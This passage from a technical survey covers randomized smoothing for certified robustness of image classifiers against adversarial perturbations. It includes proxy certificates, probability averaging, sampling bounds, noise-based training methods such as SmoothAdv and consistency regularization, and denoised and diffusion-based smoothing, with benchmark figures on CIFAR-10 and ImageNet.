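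The same comparison includes a smaller saving that keeps the guarantee. In 2024, Voráček had proposed using confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every sample size at once, so a program can stop sampling as soon as it has enough evidence. Lin and colleagues found that, on networks trained with noise, this method cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 seconds to 1.2, with almost the same certified accuracy.

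### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, also give up part of the guarantee, but they specify which part. Their proxy certificate runs the network on one noisy copy of the input and approves the prediction if the class score is above a threshold. Approval is meant to show that the prediction is safe within a chosen distance $r$.

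To set the threshold, the user needs a few hundred unlabelled inputs of the kind that the system will receive. The program runs the expensive smoothing certificate on each of them once. An approval can be false only if the expensive certificate fails, so the program looks for the lowest threshold at which it rarely approves uncertified inputs. With $N$ calibration inputs and a target error rate $\tau$, the condition is

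$$\frac{1 + \text{number of uncertified inputs approved}}{N + 1} \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

The right-hand side is smaller than $\tau$ because an attacker may also push an input towards approval. The approval decision uses a noisy copy of the input, so the Gaussian lemma limits how much the attacker can raise the probability of approval.

The guarantee limits how often the program approves a prediction that an attacker has changed. On average over future inputs, this happens at most a fraction $\tau$ of the time, where $\tau$ is 5 percent in the experiments. Because the guarantee covers only the average, the error rate can be much higher for a rare class or a particular image, whereas CERTIFY's failure probability of 0.1 percent holds for each input separately. The average is also taken over possible calibration sets, so the error rate with a single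 unlucky set can exceed $\tau$. This happened once in the experiments, with a measured rate of 5.79 percent. If the distribution of clean inputs changes after calibration, the guarantee does not hold again until the user recalibrates.

The 5 percent is also a share of all inputs, not just the approved ones. If the program approves 29 percent of inputs, the guarantee allows about one approval in six to be false.

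The table shows results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 0.14$, enough to change one pixel value by 36 steps. In the fallback mode, the program runs the computationally intensive certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input.

| Method | Share of inputs approved | Runs of the network per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 51 |
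| Proxy with fallback | 72.4% | 829 |

The proxy needs one run to decide on approval, and the other 50 produce the predicted class by majority vote. The saving is therefore a factor of 39 for the proxy alone and 2.4 with the fallback. The fallback mode approves more inputs than ordinary smoothing because it adds the proxy's false approvals to the sound certificates.

The proxy works best at small radii. At $r = 0.5$, it approves 29.0 percent of inputs, compared with 54.7 percent for ordinary smoothing. The decline occurs because the right-hand side of the calibration condition shrinks as the radius grows. With $\tau = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, it is about 2.7 percent at $r = 0.14$, 0.4 percent at $r = 0.5$ and 0.08 percent at $r = 0.75$. With 500 calibration inputs, the left-hand side is never below 0.2 percent, so no threshold can meet the condition at $r = 0.75$. A calibration that uses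 more computation, with 20,000 noisy copies per input, makes this radius reachable for a larger network.

Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for uses that can tolerate a known error rate, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate. It suits settings where an attacker can alter the inputs that arrive but not choose them. An attacker who can also choose the clean images could pick those where the proxy fails, and the average error rate would then offer no protection.

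## Averaging probabilities instead of counting votes

PREDICT and CERTIFY count votes, but soft smoothing can return a different class from the same network outputs. Suppose there are two classes and five noisy copies. On three copies the network gives A a score of 0.51, and on the other two it gives A only 0.01, with B taking the rest each time. A wins the vote by three to two, but its average score is

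$$\frac{3 \times 0.51 + 2 \times 0.01}{5} = 0.31,$$

so B wins the average by 0.69 to 0.31. The network slightly prefers A on most copies and is almost certain of B on the others. A vote ignores that difference in confidence. Averaging uses it, which helps if the network's confidence is a good guide to when it is right and hurts if the network is overconfident on a few odd copies.

### One radius formula for both

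The Gaussian lemma applies to probabilities as well as votes. Kaur and colleagues show that the tight formula of Cohen and colleagues therefore also holds for soft smoothing, with the average scores of the winner and runner-up replacing their vote shares. If the proportions in the example hold over all noisy copies, voting certifies A within $0.25\,\sigma$ of the input and averaging certifies B within $0.50\,\sigma$ of it. Both certificates are valid because they apply to different smoothed classifiers.

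Averaging scores often gives a smaller radius than counting votes. If a network gives A a score of 0.9 on every noisy copy, the votes are unanimous, so counting them gives an unlimited radius when the vote shares are known exactly. The average score of 0.9 gives a radius of only $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\,\sigma \approx 1.28\,\sigma$. The formula for this radius uses only the average, and another network could reach the same average by giving A a score of 1 on 90 percent of the copies and 0 on the rest. To change that network's smoothed prediction, an attacker might need to move the input only slightly more than $1.28\,\sigma$.

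Soft smoothing can also give the larger radius when the network is confident on the copies it assigns to the winning class and uncertain on the rest. Suppose the network gives A a score of 0.99 on 60 percent of the copies and 0.49 on the other 40 percent. A gets 60 percent of the votes, for a radius of $0.25\,\sigma$, but its average score is 0.79, for a radius of $0.81\,\sigma$.

### Sampling bounds for average scores

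The Clopper-Pearson bound works only for votes. The simplest replacement for scores between 0 and 1 is Hoeffding's inequality. If $\bar{s}$ is the average over $n$ noisy copies, then with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ the true average is at least

$$\bar{s} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

With 100,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, the subtracted amount is about 0.0059. Even a network that gives A a perfect score on every copy gets a lower limit of 0.9941, which caps the radius at about $2.5\,\sigma$, compared with $3.8\,\sigma$ for votes. For unanimous votes, the gap between the Clopper-Pearson limit and 1 shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, whereas the amount subtracted under Hoeffding's inequality shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Reaching $3.8\,\sigma$ with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 720 million copies.

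Hoeffding's inequality is this cautious because it uses only the range of the scores. It makes the same allowance whether the scores are nearly constant or swing between 0 and 1. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, use a bound by Maurer and Pontil that takes the spread of the sample into account. It is called the empirical Bernstein inequality, and it subtracts

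$$\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $V$ is the sample variance of the scores. If the scores barely vary, the first term almost disappears and the second shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With 100,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, this bound is tighter than Hoeffding's whenever the variance is below about 0.21. The largest possible variance is 0.25, for scores split evenly between 0 and 1.

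The following table applies these bounds to a network that gives the winning class the same score on every copy. The radii are in multiples of $\sigma$, and all columns except the second account for the error from sampling 100,000 copies.

| Score on every copy | Exact average | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 3.81 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.15 | 2.32 | 3.81 |
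| 0.999 | 3.09 | 2.46 | 3.04 | 3.81 |
| 1 | unlimited | 2.52 | 3.57 | 3.81 |

The variance-based bound recovers most of the radius lost by estimating the average from samples. It cannot help in the first row, where the radius is small even with the exact average.

### The runner-up's score

CERTIFY assumes that the runner-up gets everything the winner doesn't. With votes, this usually reduces the certified radius only a little, but averaged probabilities are often spread thinly over many classes. Suppose the winner averages 0.40 and no other class averages more than 0.10. Under CERTIFY's assumption there is no certificate, because the winner is below one half. The formula that uses both the winner's and the runner-up's scores gives a radius of $0.51\,\sigma$.

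To use that formula, the program needs an upper limit on the score of every rival, and each limit has some chance of being too low. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) point out that some earlier methods divided the allowed failure probability $\alpha$ by two, as if only the top two classes mattered. The sample determines which classes those are, so all $c$ limits have to hold at once, and each may fail with probability at most $\alpha/c$. For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, 10,000 copies and the empirical Bernstein bound, dividing by $c$ instead of two lowers the largest possible radius from $2.92\,\sigma$ to $2.71\,\sigma$.

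Their remedy, which they test on votes, is to group the classes. A first sample of 100 copies identifies the leading class and the runner-up, and all other classes go into one group. If that group has more votes than the runner-up, the program takes classes out of it and treats them separately. A second sample then gives a lower limit for the leader and an upper limit for each rival group. An upper limit on a group's total share also applies to each class in it, so the program needs only one limit per group. On ImageNet there were usually three to five groups. Grouping also works for averaged probabilities, since the total score of several classes is also between 0 and 1. With four groups, the ceiling in the calculation above would be $2.86\,\sigma$.

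### Certifying the confidence score

A certificate for the predicted class doesn't show how confident the network is, because hard smoothing counts a noisy copy with a score of 0.51 exactly as much as one with 0.99. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* tested whether the certified radius could be used to measure confidence, using the networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained with $\sigma = 0.25$, and found that the two were only weakly related. Some ImageNet photographs had radii above 0.9, close to the maximum of 0.95, although the network's score for the predicted class was below 0.1. Some CIFAR-10 images had scores above 0.7 but radii below 0.2.

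The paper therefore certifies the average score itself. The user picks a threshold, such as 0.8, and the program computes a radius within which the average score of the predicted class stays above that threshold. If the threshold is at least 0.5, the predicted class also stays the same, because no other class can have as high a score.

The simplest way to do this is to apply the Gaussian lemma to the average score. For the network with a constant score of 0.9, this guarantees a score above 0.8 only within

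$$\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.9) - \Phi^{-1}(0.8)\right) \approx 0.44\,\sigma.$$

As before, the loss comes from keeping only the average. The samples also show how the scores are distributed, and the paper's main method uses this distribution in three steps.

1. Choose thresholds $0 < s_1 < s_2 < \dots < s_m < 1$ and measure how often the score on a noisy copy reaches each one. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality turns these measurements into lower limits $p_1, \dots, p_m$ that all hold together with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Each limit is $\sqrt{\ln(2/\alpha)/2n}$ below the measured share.
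2. Treat "the score is at least $s_j$" as a vote. By the Gaussian lemma, the probability of this event at distance $d$ is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_j) - d/\sigma)$.
3. Add up the contributions of the thresholds, with $s_0 = 0$. The average score at distance $d$ is at least

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} (s_j - s_{j-1})\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_j) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

This lower limit falls steadily as $d$ grows, so the program can find the largest safe distance by binary search. No higher limit can be proved from the same information. In the worst case, the score drops in steps from 1 to 0 along the direction of the attack, with one step at each threshold.

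For the constant score of 0.9, a single threshold at 0.9 is enough. With 100,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, the lower limit on the share of copies that reach it is 0.9938, and the average score at distance $d$ is at least $0.9\,\Phi(2.50 - d/\sigma)$. The average score therefore stays above 0.8 within $1.28\,\sigma$, about three times the distance obtained from the average alone, and above 0.5 within $2.36\,\sigma$, compared with $1.28\,\sigma$ from the average alone. These distances are limited only because the share is estimated from a sample. With the exact share, the proof would show that the average score is at least 0.9 everywhere.

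With exact shares and enough thresholds, using the distribution never gives a worse result than using the average alone. This is because the function $p \mapsto \Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$ is convex, so applying it at every threshold and averaging the results gives a value at least as large as applying it once to the average. Sampling error can reverse this for particular inputs, though it rarely did in the experiments. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, again with 100,000 copies, the distribution-based method certified clearly more images than the simple one at radii such as 0.25. On CIFAR-10, it mostly still certified more when the simple method used the sample average with no allowance for error.

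The paper also certifies the average margin over the copies, where a copy's margin is the class's score minus the highest rival score. A positive average margin proves that the class is the prediction, even if its average score is below one half. This method certified slightly more images than requiring an average score above one half.

A guaranteed score of 0.8 means that the prediction is right 80 percent of the time only if the network is calibrated, that is, if its scores match how often it is correct. The method does not improve the base network's calibration, so an overconfident network's guaranteed scores are overconfident too.

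### From raw outputs to scores

A network's last layer produces raw outputs, or logits, which can be any real numbers. A further step turns them into scores that add up to 1. Voting gives the largest output a score of 1 and the others 0. The usual way to get probabilities is softmax, which gives class $k$ the score

$$\frac{e^{z_k/t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/t}},$$

where $z_k$ is the raw output for class $k$ and $t$ is a number called the temperature, normally 1. A lower temperature exaggerates the differences between the outputs, and as $t$ approaches zero the scores turn into votes. Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016, subtracts the same number from every output and replaces negative results with zero. It chooses the number so that the scores add up to 1. Here is what each map does to raw outputs of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.

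| Map | Scores | Winner's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.51, 0.34, 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Softmax, $t = 0.5$ | 0.65, 0.29, 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Sparsemax | 0.70, 0.30, 0 | 0.40 |
| Sparsemax, $t = 0.5$ | 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 0.80 |
| Votes | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

The choice of map doesn't affect the base network's prediction, but it can change the radius a great deal. In the example with a constant score of 0.9, the odds for A are 9 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 81 to 1, which raises the score to 0.988 and the exact radius from $1.28\,\sigma$ to $2.25\,\sigma$. The network is the same, so much of the weakness of soft smoothing in that example comes from the scale of the scores. The Gaussian lemma holds for every base classifier, so it applies with any fixed map.

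A sharper map can increase the margin, but it can also increase the variance of the scores. The 2023 paper by Delattre and colleagues describes this trade-off. Suppose A's score is 0.49 on half of the copies and 0.51 on the other half, so the variance is 0.0001. Voting turns these scores into 0 and 1 and raises the variance to 0.25, so the program needs far more copies to estimate the average equally well.

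The third quantity in the trade-off is the Lipschitz constant $L$, the fastest rate at which a score can change as the input moves. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality limits the variance of a score over noisy copies to $\sigma^2 L^2$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $L = 0.2$, the variance is at most 0.01. At that variance, the empirical Bernstein bound subtracts about 0.0014 from the average score over 100,000 copies, a quarter of what Hoeffding's bound subtracts. A network whose scores change slowly is therefore easier to certify by sampling, but its scores may separate the classes less.

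LVM-RS, a procedure by Delattre and colleagues, tries softmax, sparsemax and votes at 50 temperatures on a small first sample. It picks the combination that gives the largest radius and certifies the image with a second sample. Delattre and colleagues compared it with ordinary voting, using a strong base classifier that removes the noise from each copy before classifying it. For each radius, the table gives the certified accuracy at the best of three noise levels.

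| Dataset | Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Votes | 86.7% | 58.3% | 29.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LVM-RS | 88.5% | 60.2% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet | Votes | 79.9% | 69.6% | 51.6% |
| ImageNet | LVM-RS | 80.7% | 69.8% | 53.9% |

The gains are modest, and the guarantee is weaker than it looks. The paper's appendix explains that the procedure selects a classifier for each input and that the certificate at $x$ covers only the classifier selected there. At a nearby $x'$, the procedure may select a different map, and so a different smoothed classifier. In the five-copy example, the vote certifies A and the average certifies B at the same input, so a procedure that switches between them can change its answer well inside either radius. Varying the noise level with the input caused the same problem. Choosing one map in advance on other images and using it for all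 inputs would restore the guarantee, probably with smaller gains.

The algorithm as printed also allows each class's limit to fail with probability $\alpha$ instead of $\alpha/c$. This makes the reported radii slightly too large for the stated confidence, especially on ImageNet.

### Adding the network's own Lipschitz constant

A known Lipschitz constant is the kind of further fact about $f$ that can support a radius larger than the average scores alone allow. Delattre and colleagues proved that if a score between 0 and 1 has Lipschitz constant $L$, its average over Gaussian noise has a Lipschitz constant of at most

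$$L\,\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2}\,L\sigma}\right) \le \min\left\{L,\ \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\right\},$$

where $\operatorname{erf}(u) = 2\Phi(u\sqrt{2}) - 1$. The two terms on the right are the limits from the network alone and from the noise alone. The proof pairs each noisy copy with its mirror image on the other side of $x$. If the two copies are a distance $2|z|$ apart along the direction of the attack, their scores differ by at most $2L|z|$ and never by more than 1. Averaging the smaller of these two limits gives the formula. The gain is largest when the network and the noise give the same limit. The combined limit is then 21 percent lower than either, which makes the radius about 26 percent larger.

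In a test on CIFAR-10, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 5 had a certified accuracy at radius 0.25 of 27.2 percent using only the network's constant, 28.2 percent using only the noise, and 39.1 percent using both. All three figures come from a simple formula that divides the top class's lead over the runner-up by a multiple of the Lipschitz constant, so they do not show that using both improves on the tight Gaussian formula.

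For ordinary networks, a useful value of $L$ is hard to find. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a valid upper limit, but usually one too large to be useful. For a ResNet-110 trained with noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, Delattre and colleagues later reported a product of about 9.7 billion, while the steepest slope they found by gradient search near the test images was only about 19. The search may have missed steeper places, so the smaller number cannot support a certificate. Radii based on such estimates came closer to the accuracy they measured under attack, which they say partly explains why smoothed classifiers resist attacks better than their certificates guarantee.

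### Gradients of an averaged network

Averages have useful gradients, an advantage that does not depend on the radius. A vote share changes only in jumps. It is also coarse, since with eight noisy copies and 1,000 classes, at least 992 classes have a share of exactly zero. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness*, therefore averaged softmax scores during training, although the classifier they certified counted votes.

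Repeatedly changing a photograph to raise an ordinary network's score for "dog" usually produces something that looks like the original photograph with noise on it. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2019 that the same procedure on an adversarially trained network produces images that look like the target class, a property researchers call perceptually aligned gradients. Kaur and colleagues used gradients of averages to study whether smoothed networks have this property too.

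They used a ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy ImageNet photographs, with $\sigma = 0.5$. Starting from a photograph, they took 300 steps to raise the average raw output for a chosen class. At each step they drew 20 noise samples, averaged the gradients, moved the image, and kept it within an L2 distance of 40 from the original. A change of 40 can alter every pixel value by about 26 steps out of 255. It is also about 21 times the largest radius CERTIFY could return at this noise level with 100,000 copies.

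The images took on recognizable features of the target class, as they did for an adversarially trained network. With more noise, the procedure tended to draw a single object, while with less noise it scattered features over the image. When it started from a random blur in the typical colours of a class, the results resembled the class but often lacked overall coherence. One image of a solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes. Using more than 20 noise samples made little difference, and even a single sample gave only slightly less developed images.

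The experiment averaged raw outputs, whereas soft smoothing averages probabilities. Kaur and colleagues also tried raising the logarithm of the average probability, but the resulting images looked less convincing. Raw outputs have no fixed range, so the Gaussian lemma does not apply to their average. The images are therefore evidence about a classifier similar to, but not the same as, the certified one.

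The result shows that adversarial training is not the only way to get such gradients. Kaur and colleagues take it as support for the hypothesis that such gradients are a general property of robust classifiers, but the evidence covers only two kinds of robust network, and they do not explain the link. They judged the images only by eye. The experiment also does not show that a network with such gradients must be robust.

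It also leaves open whether the averaging is responsible. The network without smoothing in the comparison was trained on ordinary photographs and the smoothed one on noisy photographs, and training on noise might produce much of the effect by itself. To separate the two, one would need to follow the gradients of the noise-trained network without adding noise, and those of the ordinary network with noise.

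## Making a network accurate on noisy images

The Gaussian guarantee holds for every base classifier $f$, but it is useful only if $f$ is accurate on noisy images. The certified radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, and when the prediction is correct, $p_A$ is the share of noisy copies that $f$ classifies correctly. A radius of 0.5 requires a $p_A$ of 97.7 percent at $\sigma = 0.25$, 84.1 percent at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 69.1 percent at $\sigma = 1$.

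A network trained on clean images is usually much less accurate on noisy ones. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed an ordinary ResNet-50 without retraining it. The smoothed classifier labeled 12 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly and certified 4 percent at radius 0.5. A CIFAR-10 network smoothed the same way was 9 percent accurate, no better than guessing, and certified 3 percent at the same radius.

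Training shapes a network's outputs only on inputs similar to its training images. A photograph with heavy noise is unlike any of those images, so the network's output for it is largely arbitrary.

### Training with Gaussian noise

The simplest remedy is to train on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues added fresh Gaussian noise to each training image and kept its label. If $F_y$ is the network's score for the correct class $y$, this training minimizes the average loss

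$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[-\ln F_y(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

If the average loss on noisy copies of an image is low, the correct class gets a high share of the votes. When the network votes for the wrong class on a copy, it gives the correct class a score of at most one half, so the loss on that copy is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The share of wrong votes is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.69. For example, if the average loss is 0.015, the correct class gets at least 97.8 percent of the votes.

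In the comparison by Salman, Sun and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained this way certified 52 percent of photographs at radius 0.5, against 4 percent for the network trained on clean images. (Cohen and colleagues had reported 49 percent.)

### When noise training makes things worse

Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that noise training helps on some distributions of inputs but not on others. They studied problems with two classes and measured the smoothed classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs. Their results depend on the interference distance, roughly the average distance between separate regions of the same class. On some distributions where these regions are far enough apart, any amount of training noise increases the error, while on some where they are close together, some amount reduces it.

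The one-dimensional example shows how noise training can hurt. Suppose that B is correct between 0.9 and 1.1, that A is correct everywhere else, and that inputs are spread evenly over a wide range. A network that learns this rule perfectly from clean data and is then smoothed with $\sigma = 0.1$ returns B from about 0.907 to 1.093. A network trained on inputs with the same noise learns this narrower interval before it is smoothed, because most noisy inputs that land just inside the true border started in A. Smoothing then narrows the interval again, to between 0.916 and 1.084, so the error is more than twice that of the smoothed network trained on clean data.

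Now suppose that B is correct from 0 to 1 and from 1.2 to 2.2, with a narrow gap of A between them. Smoothing a perfect classifier with $\sigma = 1.5$ gives one that never predicts B, because B never gets half of the votes. Training with noise of 0.3 makes the base classifier predict B everywhere from 0 to 2.2, because most noisy inputs that land in the gap come from the B regions on either side. After smoothing, it predicts B from about 0.48 to 1.72. It is wrong in the gap but right on about half of the B region, rather than none of it.

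Experiments by Pal and Sulam on MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggest that real images are in the range where training on noise helps. They also found that the best noise level for training can differ from the level used for smoothing. The theorems assume that the network learns the best possible rule for its training distribution. Another reason to train real networks on noise is that clean training data does not determine how they classify noisy images.

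### SmoothAdv

In 2019, Salman and colleagues improved on noise training by combining it with adversarial training. Their method, SmoothAdv, attacks the smoothed classifier during training instead of the base classifier. For a training image $x$ with label $y$, it looks for the nearby image $x'$ that maximizes

$$-\ln\, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[F_y(x'+\varepsilon)\big].$$

The order of the logarithm and the average matters. Cohen and colleagues had tried attacks that maximize the average of the negative logarithms, $\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[-\ln F_y(x'+\varepsilon)]$, and found them ineffective. Suppose the classifier gives the correct class a score of 0.9 on nine noisy copies of one candidate image and 0.000001 on the tenth, and a score of 0.4 on all ten copies of another candidate. The average of the negative logarithms is 1.48 for the first candidate and 0.92 for the second, so that attack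 would choose the first. But the first candidate has an average score of 0.81 and does not fool the smoothed classifier. SmoothAdv's objective is 0.21 for the first and 0.92 for the second, so it picks the second, which has the lower average score.

Each round of training has three steps.

1. Draw between one and eight noise samples for the image.
2. Use these samples to estimate the gradient of the objective, and take several steps that raise it while staying within a set L2 distance of $x$.
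3. Add the same noise samples to the resulting image and train the network to give these copies the correct label.

SmoothAdv is a heuristic, like all adversarial training, but the certificates from CERTIFY are valid however the network was trained. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier produced noticeably lower certified accuracy, because it prepares the network for small changes to clean images, not large random noise.

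### Consistency regularization

SmoothAdv is slow because it has to run an attack for every training image. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, got similar results on CIFAR-10 without one. They noticed that if a network gives the same scores on every noisy copy of an image, the vote is unanimous and the radius is as large as it can be. They therefore added a penalty for disagreement between copies:

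$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\Big[\ell\big(F(x+\varepsilon),\, y\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(F(x+\varepsilon),\, \bar F(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $\bar F(x)$ is the average of the scores over the noisy copies, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is ordinary noise training, which is still necessary because a network can be perfectly consistent by labeling every image "cat".

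Two noisy copies per image are enough to estimate the penalty. One of Jeong and Shin's CIFAR-10 networks trained 2.7 times faster and was more robust than networks from the other methods they tested. Adding the penalty to SmoothAdv raised the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 0.785 to 0.799.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) collected the certified accuracies in the table from the original papers. Each figure is for the best of three noise levels, and none of these networks was trained on extra data.

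| Training method | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1.5 | ImageNet, radius 3.0 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (2019) | 49% | 29% | 12% | 43% | 22% |
| SmoothAdv (2019) | 56% | 37% | 20% | 57.6% | 38.3% |
| Consistency (2020) | 50% | 34% | 17% | 58.1% | 37.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the two newer methods perform about equally well, and both do much better than plain noise training. On ImageNet, the consistency penalty helps little at radius 0.5 and more at larger radii. By 2022, other training methods and ensembles of networks had raised the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 to 57 percent.

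### A denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier

All of these methods train the classifier itself, which takes a lot of computation for a large network and is impossible for someone who can only use it through an online service. Denoised smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a second network, a denoiser, in front of it. The program adds noise to the image, the denoiser removes as much of the noise as possible, and the classifier labels the result.

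The Gaussian proof covers this arrangement without any change. Write $D$ for the denoiser and $h$ for the unchanged classifier, and define

$$f(z) = h(D(z)).$$

This $f$ takes a noisy image $z$ and returns one class, so it is a base classifier. The only condition is that the denoiser receives no information about the input except the noisy copy. If the denoiser makes random choices, averaging over them turns each vote into a fractional vote, and the proof also holds for fractional votes.

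The certificate applies to the smoothed version of the denoiser and $h$ together, and $h$ on its own is as easy to attack as before. The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, not the attacker's perturbation. This is much easier because the defender knows the exact distribution of that noise.

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. They got better results by training the denoiser so that the classifier gives the denoised image the same label as the clean one than by minimizing the squared difference between the two images. A denoised image can be close to the original by that measure and still be misclassified. Training for matching labels requires gradients from the classifier, so for a classifier that they could only query, they trained the denoiser on stand-in networks instead.

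The denoiser raised the unchanged ImageNet classifier's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4 percent to 33 percent, or to 31 percent with stand-ins. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 3 percent to 41 percent, or to 20 percent with stand-ins. Salman and colleagues also applied the method to commercial image services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. They regarded the certified accuracy of a classifier trained on noisy images, 52 percent on ImageNet, as an upper limit for their approach.

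### Diffusion models as denoisers

Two years later, Carlini and colleagues passed that limit with a better denoiser. They used a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it. The model learns to do this by removing Gaussian noise of many strengths from real images, the same task that denoised smoothing requires.

The two methods add noise in slightly different ways. Smoothing adds noise to an image and leaves the image itself as it is. A diffusion model also shrinks the image, so that at time step $t$ its noisy image is

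$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;e, \qquad e \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ increases. Multiplying the smoothed copy $x + \varepsilon$ by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ gives the right image term, and noise with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha_t}$. For the noise to match as well, this has to equal $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$, so

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha_t = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

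The program finds the time step with this value of $\alpha_t$, multiplies the noisy copy by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ and passes it to the diffusion model. The pixel scale must also match the model's. These diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of the usual 0 to 1, which doubles all distances. A noise level of 0.25 on the usual scale therefore becomes 0.5, so the right time step is the one where $\alpha_t = 0.8$.

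Diffusion models usually remove noise in hundreds of small steps, but Carlini and colleagues ran theirs once and used its first estimate of the clean image. This was much faster and made the classifier more accurate. The usual process adds fresh noise at every step, which destroys information about the original that the model replaces with invented detail. The result looks sharper but may show a different object. A sampler that adds no fresh noise avoids this problem. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of $\sigma = 1$, it raised one classifier's accuracy from 35.8 to 53.8 percent, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per image.

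Training on many noise levels seems to explain much of diffusion models' advantage over earlier denoisers. Carlini and colleagues trained one diffusion model only on noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ and another on the full range of noise levels. On images with noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, a CIFAR-10 classifier was 60.1 percent accurate after the first model denoised them and 72.3 percent accurate after the second did.

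### Checking the 71 percent figure

The best-known result from this work is a certified accuracy of 71.1 percent on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best. This was with $\sigma = 0.25$, and accuracy on unaltered photographs was 82.8 percent. The denoiser had 552 million parameters and the classifier, BEiT-large, had 305 million. Neither needed further training, but the classifier had already been trained on more images than ImageNet contains, unlike the earlier methods in the comparison.

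The limits of sampling don't rule out this figure. A unanimous vote over 10,000 noisy copies of a photograph certifies a radius of $3.2\,\sigma$, or 0.80, which is more than 0.5. Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000 photographs, and the result for another random sample of that size could easily differ by up to three percentage points. Allowing for false certificates at the usual failure rate of 0.1 percent lowers the figure by less than a point.

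Later tests of the same models gave somewhat lower numbers. Sun and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment at $\sigma = 0.5$ and certified 64.4 percent at radius 0.5, compared with 67.8 percent originally. They did not repeat it at $\sigma = 0.25$, but on CIFAR-10 at that noise level they certified 57.0 percent at radius 0.5, compared with 63.0 percent originally. They drew a tenth as many noisy copies, which should explain only a small part of the gap at this radius. The 71 percent is therefore a credible result for one experiment, but a repeat might well come out a few points lower.

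Extra data was not essential on CIFAR-10. A network of 36 million parameters trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7 percent certified accuracy at radius 0.5, and brief further training on denoised images raised this to 63.8 percent. A larger network with extra data and the same further training reached 65.5 percent. Carlini and colleagues did not run this comparison on ImageNet.

The method was weaker at large radii. At radius 3.0 on ImageNet, it certified 13.1 percent of images, while an ensemble method from 2021 certified 23.4 percent. Carlini and colleagues suspect that when the noise is very heavy, the diffusion model generates details that were not in the original image and that suggest the wrong class.

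### Diffusion purification

Also in 2022, Nie and colleagues proposed diffusion purification, which uses diffusion models to remove adversarial perturbations from images. It can use the same networks as diffusion denoised smoothing, but Nie and colleagues gave no certificate and measured only its accuracy under existing attacks.

Salman, Sun and colleagues recount that several early defenses also tried to remove adversarial perturbations by processing the image, and that stronger attacks soon broke them. Purification is hard to test well because a proper attack has to average gradients over the random draws, as with random resizing, and also compute those gradients through every denoising step.

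A certificate avoids this problem but requires running both networks thousands of times per image. At the speed Carlini and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, processing the 100,000 noisy copies of one image takes about two minutes.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

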